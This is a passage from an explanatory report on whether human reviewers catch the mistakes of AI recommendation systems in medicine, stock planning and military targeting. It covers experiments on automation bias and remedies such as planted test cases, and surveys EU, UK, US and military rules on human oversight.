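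When the advice was wrong, people also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The dislike was mild on average. Asked whether they would use the system frequently, participants gave the forcing designs 3.6 out of 5 and the others 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. But they found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the forcing, and they were the ones who clearly preferred to do without it.

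Later results are mixed. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found cognitive forcing made automation bias worse. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, researchers showed people only part of an explanation to make them work out the rest. The 264 participants in one experiment looked for the shortest path through a network, and the 210 in another corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full ones reduced it more. The tasks may explain this result, since anyone can check a proposed path by adding up the distances, but a doctor can't check a heatmap with a similar calculation.

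### Planting test cases

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Airports counter this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners therefore see threat images more often and get feedback, and that the method also measures their performance.

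Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the principle with 102 students who searched for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared on 10% of 250 screens. When the researchers added 50 screens with feedback, either scattered among the others or in one batch, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, with almost no increase in false alarms. Further experiments showed that the planted targets helped mainly with real targets that looked like them, and that they worked by making targets seem more common rather than through the feedback.

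For medicine, Becker and colleagues describe planted cases, such as scans with known cancers added to a radiologist's workload, only as a possibility. Adding 50 such scans to 1,000 screening mammograms that include five cancers would raise the share with cancer from 0.5% to 5.2% and give radiologists 5% more scans to read. A hospital would have to keep the fictitious patients out of its records, and someone would have to replace the planted cases regularly. According to *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020), at least 100 images in the library used at airports need replacing every year.

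Planted cases also measure *d*, the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, which institutions otherwise rarely know. This use matters more for orchestration layers. If officers catch 60 of 100 planted wrong targets, *d* is roughly 60% for mistakes of that kind. The planted mistakes would have to resemble real ones, including outdated records, and a software lock would have to stop approved test targets from reaching a weapon.

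### Showing confidence and referring uncertain cases

Reviewers who know a system's confidence in each proposal can concentrate on the doubtful ones, but just displaying the figure may not be enough. In the meal experiment, one group saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, and did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

A stronger version lets the system decide the cases in which it has high confidence and sends people the rest. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team. AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice made performance worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposed that AI read the cases in which it is confident and that clinicians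 read the others, seeing AI advice only when they are unsure.

Whether this reduces mistakes depends on what reviewers do with the extra time. Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong. It assigns high confidence to 800, of which 8 are wrong, and low confidence to 200, of which 42 are wrong. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 and catches 60% of the mistakes misses 20. One who checks only the 200 low-confidence proposals and catches mistakes at the same rate misses about 25, including the 8 in the unchecked proposals. To do better than full review, the reviewer has to catch more than 71% of the mistakes among the 200, which may be realistic with five times as long for each proposal.

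The MASAI trial tested a cautious form of this approach in real care, with good results. It used a risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist, so a person still saw every scan. The approach is riskier where a system's confidence depends on records that may be wrong. If every database it consults wrongly lists a building as a barracks, software can label the building a barracks with high confidence, and no one would review the mistake.

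### Training and warnings

In three experiments with a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that warning people about AI's errors and biases reduced the AI's influence on their decisions. Warnings are easy to add, but a general warning does not help people tell which advice is wrong, so it may also make them reject good advice.

The evidence for longer training is weaker. Wrong advice misled many of the doctors in Pakistan even after a 20-hour course, and the West Point cadets' advantage over the public may come from how the academy selects them. The timing of training might matter. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that explanations helped less experienced readers of breast scans more than experienced ones, and argues for teaching people to work with AI early in their careers.

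### Checking against different evidence

Explanations, forced reflection and similar remedies make a reviewer look harder at the evidence already on the screen, but they cannot correct a record that misleads both the system and the reviewer. In the earlier example, 20 of the 50 wrong proposals came from shared records and the reviewer caught 60% of the other 30, which left 32 wrong approvals. Raising that catch rate to 80% would leave 26 wrong approvals, and raising it to 100% would leave 20. A check against a separate source that exposed 60% of the record errors would also leave 20, without any improvement in the reviewer.

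A check is independent only if it uses a separate source of information. A planner can phone the warehouse to ask whether stock is really spare, and a doctor can order a blood test. An analyst who has not seen the nomination can look up a building in recent images or on the internet. Doing so might have revealed the school in Minab. A second person who reads the same file adds much less. Becker and colleagues note conflicting evidence on whether a second searcher reduces missed rare targets, even when the misses come from ordinary lapses of attention, and warn that the cost may be prohibitive. If an independent check takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours of analysts' time.

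A second AI system is cheaper than a second analyst but may be less independent than it looks. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, had language models play several medical specialists, who each assessed a published case and then agreed on a joint report. An AI judge calibrated against physicians' ratings scored the joint reports higher than the leading specialist's opinion alone. But in each panel one model played every role using the same case description, so a false test result could mislead every simulated specialist. The paper also cites evidence that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view, and a benchmark in which systems of this kind used more than ten times as much text for moderate gains in accuracy.

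An automated checker can also make human reviewers less careful. Suppose a reviewer gets 50 wrong proposals and catches 60% of them, letting 20 through. If a checker removes half of the 50 first and the reviewer stays as careful, only 10 get through. But if the reviewer comes to trust the checker and catches only 20% of the remaining 25, 20 get through, as many as without the checker. Palantir's added check for inconsistent intelligence carries this risk. Designers could reduce it by listing which sources the checker consulted and how old they were, instead of showing a green tick, or by hiding the checker's result until the reviewer has decided.

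### Evidence from logistics and targeting

Most of these tests used written cases, archived scans or simple online tasks. Logistics has one good field result, from Zara's clearer display of the revenue measure, but that display addressed people who rejected good advice rather than people who accepted bad advice. Systems that alert planners only to exceptions already use a form of selective referral, but their published benefits are mostly projections. The uses of planted cases closest to logistics are in customs and security work. In 2016, *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* reported that researchers were exploring planted cases for cargo inspectors, with experts merging threats into the X-ray images by hand.

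There is less evidence from targeting. In *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve proposals that came from a system. Extra detail removed that difference, but it may not have made them better at judging the proposals. There is no public count of what Palantir's check has missed. There also appear to be no published tests of whether officers who approve targets do better when they judge before seeing the advice, are made to reflect, or are given planted cases. Such tests could safely be run in exercises such as Scarlet Dragon, which already use practice targets. Organisers could plant outdated records in the target list and compare how many officers catch under each arrangement.

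## What laws and military rules require

The main laws on human oversight require that a person be able to intervene, but they rarely require anyone to measure whether that person catches mistakes. A doctor at an insurance company or an officer reviewing targets could spend a few seconds on each entry in a ranked list and approve it. Few rules clearly forbid this, and several do not apply to the software at all.

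### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers the systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
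- interpret the output correctly;
- override or disregard the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

A reviewer who approves entries in seconds may have all five abilities without using any of them. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no limit on the share of mistakes that reviewers may miss. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no such figures. A supplier might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a paragraph in the manual. The experiments give little reason to expect that to help much, since many of the doctors in Pakistan remained susceptible to wrong advice even after a 20-hour course.

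A regulator could still object to the quick approvals. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and an insurer whose doctors spend 1.2 seconds on each claim would struggle to call their oversight effective. But Article 14 mainly binds the supplier, who doesn't control the doctors' workload. The supplier can specify measures for the user to carry out, such as a minimum review time, and Article 26 obliges users to follow the supplier's instructions. In practice, the amount of oversight required may therefore depend on how strict those instructions are.

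A more concrete rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify each identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where they consider it disproportionate. The rule does not require the two people to use different evidence, so the same blurred photograph could mislead both.

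### Which systems Article 14 covers, and from when

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's classification depends on its intended use, so adding a human reviewer does not take it out of the high-risk class. Suppliers can claim an exemption for narrow procedural tasks and for preparatory work. Sorting visa documents into fixed folders would qualify, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful", ranking them, or recommending an outcome in a particular case would not. If several tools jointly influence a decision, the Commission would treat them as one system, even if some of them would be exempt alone. This explicitly includes AI agents that work together, so splitting an orchestration layer's work into small, harmless-looking steps would not exempt it.

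The Commission's draft classes as high-risk software that ranks patients in an emergency department, and software that listens to waiting emergency calls and alerts staff to the life-threatening ones, even though people make the final decision. The draft is less strict about systems that gather information. It exempts a system that combines data from drones, sensors and rescuers to show a commander where casualties are, because the system presents facts without evaluating them. But a display that omits a casualty can mislead the commander as badly as a wrong ranking. The draft also exempts a system that prepares information for placing firefighters before a likely wildfire, partly because analysts and a commander will check its work. That reason is in tension with the principle that human approval alone does not lower the risk class.

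The draft, which the European Commission published in May 2026, is not binding and covers only classification. Guidance on how to meet the oversight requirements was still to come at that time.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July, largely because the technical standards that companies need were late.

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
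|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as ranking emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules don't apply to systems already on the market on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the law firm Cooley, the exception also covers copies of an unchanged product sold after the relevant date. If a supplier first sold a stroke triage tool in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design, a private hospital could buy it in 2029 and the tool would never have to meet Article 14.

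Stroke triage software is normally a medical device, so the 2028 date would apply. It is less clear which rules apply to tools that rank emergency patients and are also medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reads the draft as applying both the rules for regulated products and the list of uses at once. Under the draft's own wording, however, the list applies only if the rules for regulated products do not.

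### When a score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to some rankings. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an institution cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement, such as having an employee just click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who spends a few seconds on each case would probably not meet this standard.

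In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a bank refused a person a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Here, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that if the score were treated as merely preparatory, companies could circumvent Article 22 of the GDPR by dividing the work between them.

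The ruling is the clearest legal recognition that software can determine an outcome before a person formally decides. However, it concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it does not directly settle cases where a hospital or insurer produces its own. The bank's refusal rate is also ambiguous evidence, because a careful loan officer may agree with an accurate score as often as one who never opens the file. A court would need to know what the officer looked at to tell the two apart.

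Article 22 may change. In 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the member states' compromise text dropped the proposal, so they seemed to share some of the concern.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

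Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful. The Act's provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

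The quick reviewer would probably fail this test too, but the consequences are milder than the wording suggests. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the outcome and ask for a person to intervene. The rules are stricter for decisions based on sensitive data, including health data. For other decisions, human review can come afterwards, and only if the person affected asks for it. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, so a safeguard that depends on such requests may leave most mistakes uncorrected.

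### The US exemption for clinical software

American law uses the possibility of human review to decide which medical software the FDA regulates. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
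3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion excludes radiology triage tools, so the FDA regulates them no matter how carefully radiologists check their flags. For other software, the fourth criterion is usually the hardest to meet. It concerns what the software makes possible and what its maker intends, so exempt software does not become a device even if a particular doctor accepts every recommendation in three seconds.

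The FDA's guidance treats software for time-critical decisions as unlikely to qualify for exemption from its device rules, since a doctor may not have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. This is one of the few rules that connect oversight to the time available, although it depends on the urgency of the medical decision, not the doctor's workload. Earlier guidance also expected software to offer a list of options. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this expectation. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria.

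The exemption gives companies a good reason to show the sources and logic behind their advice. But people who can read the basis for a recommendation may still miss its mistakes. CORA's citations showed physicians the basis for its answers, yet those who thought a cited passage supported a wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct one.

### Why stock orders are almost free of such rules

The planner who approves a transfer of 1,000 units in three seconds breaks none of these rules. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and does not include ordinary purchasing, stock planning or delivery. Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals from decisions about them, and a decision about stock is normally not about an individual. The AI Act does require companies to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, but the July amendments softened that duty, which used to require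 a "sufficient" level of knowledge.

A shop's software for ordering ready meals faces almost no legal oversight duty, but software that assigns its employees' tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits is on the high-risk list. Systems that control the safety of water, gas or electricity supplies are also on the list. This division is reasonable where a bad order costs only money, but harder to defend for a hospital's medicine stocks, where a bad order can leave a patient without treatment. General rules on medical care still apply there, however.

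### The duty to verify a target

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so an officer's main legal duties come from the law of armed conflict. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is military. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. Article 52 requires attackers to presume that a school or home is not in military use if there is doubt.

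Whether a few seconds of review are enough depends on what else was feasible. States generally understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A Patriot crew that believes a missile is approaching may be able to do very little, while an officer planning a strike for the next morning can order new images. The duty also covers everyone who plans the attack, so a quick final approval can be lawful if analysts verified the target properly beforehand and nothing has changed. A careful commander does not make up for a planning process that never checked an old record. The UN mission's finding that the United States relied on insufficiently verified intelligence at Minab concerns the preparation as much as the final approval.

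Armed forces partly control how much verification is feasible. A headquarters that chooses to strike 1,000 targets in a day, with one civilian-harm specialist instead of ten, leaves its officers less time and help to verify each target. If lawyers judge feasibility only by the time and help an officer had, they do not examine the choice of pace. The better reading of the treaty seems to be that the commanders who set the pace are themselves planning attacks and must justify that pace, but the treaty does not specify how much time or how many staff verification requires.

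An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a scenario in which an officer receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, and a legal adviser has 30 of those seconds. The ally's analysts have watched the target for 16 hours, but the officer has never met them. Approving the strike could be lawful if the analysts' work was sound, but the officer has almost no way to check it. The article proposes a short script for legal advisers, whose first question is whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. An officer who simply approved the top of a list could not answer that question.

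### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Military policies use more general language. The Cove compares the standards Australia's allies have adopted with the one a group of states wants.

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (reissued 2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" |
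| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Statement by 42 states (September 2025) | "meaningful human control" |

The US directive requires that weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate" levels of judgement. Like Article 14 of the AI Act, this provides an opportunity that a hurried officer may not use. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the American government defended "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. That flexibility makes sense for missile defence, but it gives an inspector little basis for deciding that 20 seconds was too short.

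Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, makes a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop" in *The End of the Loop* (2026). He argues that it sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement and that its meaning depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. A 2024 White House framework nonetheless uses the phrase, forbidding agencies from using AI to remove a "human in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons, although a president who approved a machine's assessment within seconds would still be in the loop.

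DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting and apply it at every stage from development to use. He thinks the Pentagon already follows such a standard, but in a disjointed way.

### Software that only recommends

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify possible targets, bring them to an operator's attention and rank them. The directive clearly covers a missile battery with such functions. Maven is headquarters software that connects to many weapons but isn't part of any of them, so it is doubtful that the directive covers it. Even if it did, the special review by senior officials is meant for weapons that select targets themselves, and a person formally selects the targets when Maven is used. DiNapoli calls the lack of specific rules on AI in target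 development a regulatory gap.

Other rules partly fill the gap. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), by Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau of the US Army, cites the Army's targeting manual, which gives commanders final authority over targets and acceptable risk. Fecteau describes how analysts verify intelligence and lawyers review it before a commander decides. This process is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it does not establish that each person examines the evidence afresh. Fecteau warns that they may increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it.

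States also have to review the legality of new weapons and new "means or methods of warfare" under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. Lawyers disagree about whether decision-support software counts, and The Cove raises the question of whether armed forces must repeat the review when a supplier retrains or replaces the model. This matters in practice because Maven has run on more than one company's language models, and a review of one model would reveal little about the mistakes another would make.

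In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of states have endorsed. It covers military uses of AI beyond weapons and calls for training to reduce automation bias, but it is not legally binding.

### The UN talks and Congress

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years. Their agreement of 21 November 2026 did not produce a treaty. A group of government experts has been drafting a text, but whether it will be binding is undecided. The United States prefers non-binding measures, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

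Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to an officer working from a ranked list of targets. The experts' earlier draft text described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Maven and Lavender would not fit that description, because a person approves each attack. Negotiators could widen the scope, but that would make agreement harder, since many more armed forces use AI to analyse intelligence than have weapons that choose their own targets.

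Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would prohibit the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. It too addresses machines that act alone, so a brief approval could satisfy its authorisation requirement. The bill will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before ending in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

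### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

The rules above assume that a person with enough information, training and authority can keep a flawed system in check. Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, challenged this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the software, and others demanded that human input be meaningful. Green's argument has two steps:

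1. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. They follow wrong advice, override right advice and often judge the software's quality poorly.
2. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a questionable algorithm because a person will supervise it, and when it causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

The second step in Green's argument is that an ineffective oversight rule can do harm, by leading people to accept a system they would otherwise have rejected. Cigna's reviews show how this could happen outside government, since a doctor's signature made each denial look like a medical judgement. Official assurances that a human makes every final decision to strike could have the same effect.

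Green proposes shifting the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. A hospital that wanted to rely on radiologists to catch a tool's mistakes would first have to test whether they do. Untested oversight would not meet this standard, even if radiologists spent ten minutes on each approval instead of a few seconds.

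One reply is that people are in the loop for more than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists other roles, such as slowing a process down, giving reasons and treating those affected with dignity. A benefits officer who rarely corrects the software may still be valuable to a claimant who wants to be heard. But a reviewer who never opens the file does none of these things and can only take the blame. Crootof and colleagues share much of Green's concern, and they criticise lawmakers for adding a human without deciding what the human is for.

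Critics can also object that the first step is too general, because people can evidently work well with some systems. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts from the TREWS sepsis system, and the clinics in Nairobi made fewer errors when an AI checked their decisions. This weakens the claim that oversight fails everywhere, but it supports Green's remedy, because only a test can show which arrangements work.

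A stronger objection is that people may die during the delay. If a sepsis alert would save ten lives a month, six months of testing would mean 60 deaths that it could have prevented. Existing practice rarely has to pass a comparable test, so a strict rule could keep a bad manual process in place when an automated one would be better. An agency could reduce the delay by introducing a system gradually and measuring the results, as the Houston-area hospitals did with their stroke software. Green demands evidence before adoption, while this approach would still require evidence but gather it during the rollout.

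Public approval is the hardest part to apply to targeting because an armed force cannot publish its target lists or its software's weaknesses. It could show test results in confidence to legislators or independent inspectors. These reviewers would be a poor substitute for the public if they depended on the military for all their information, but they could still ask how many planted errors military officers had caught.
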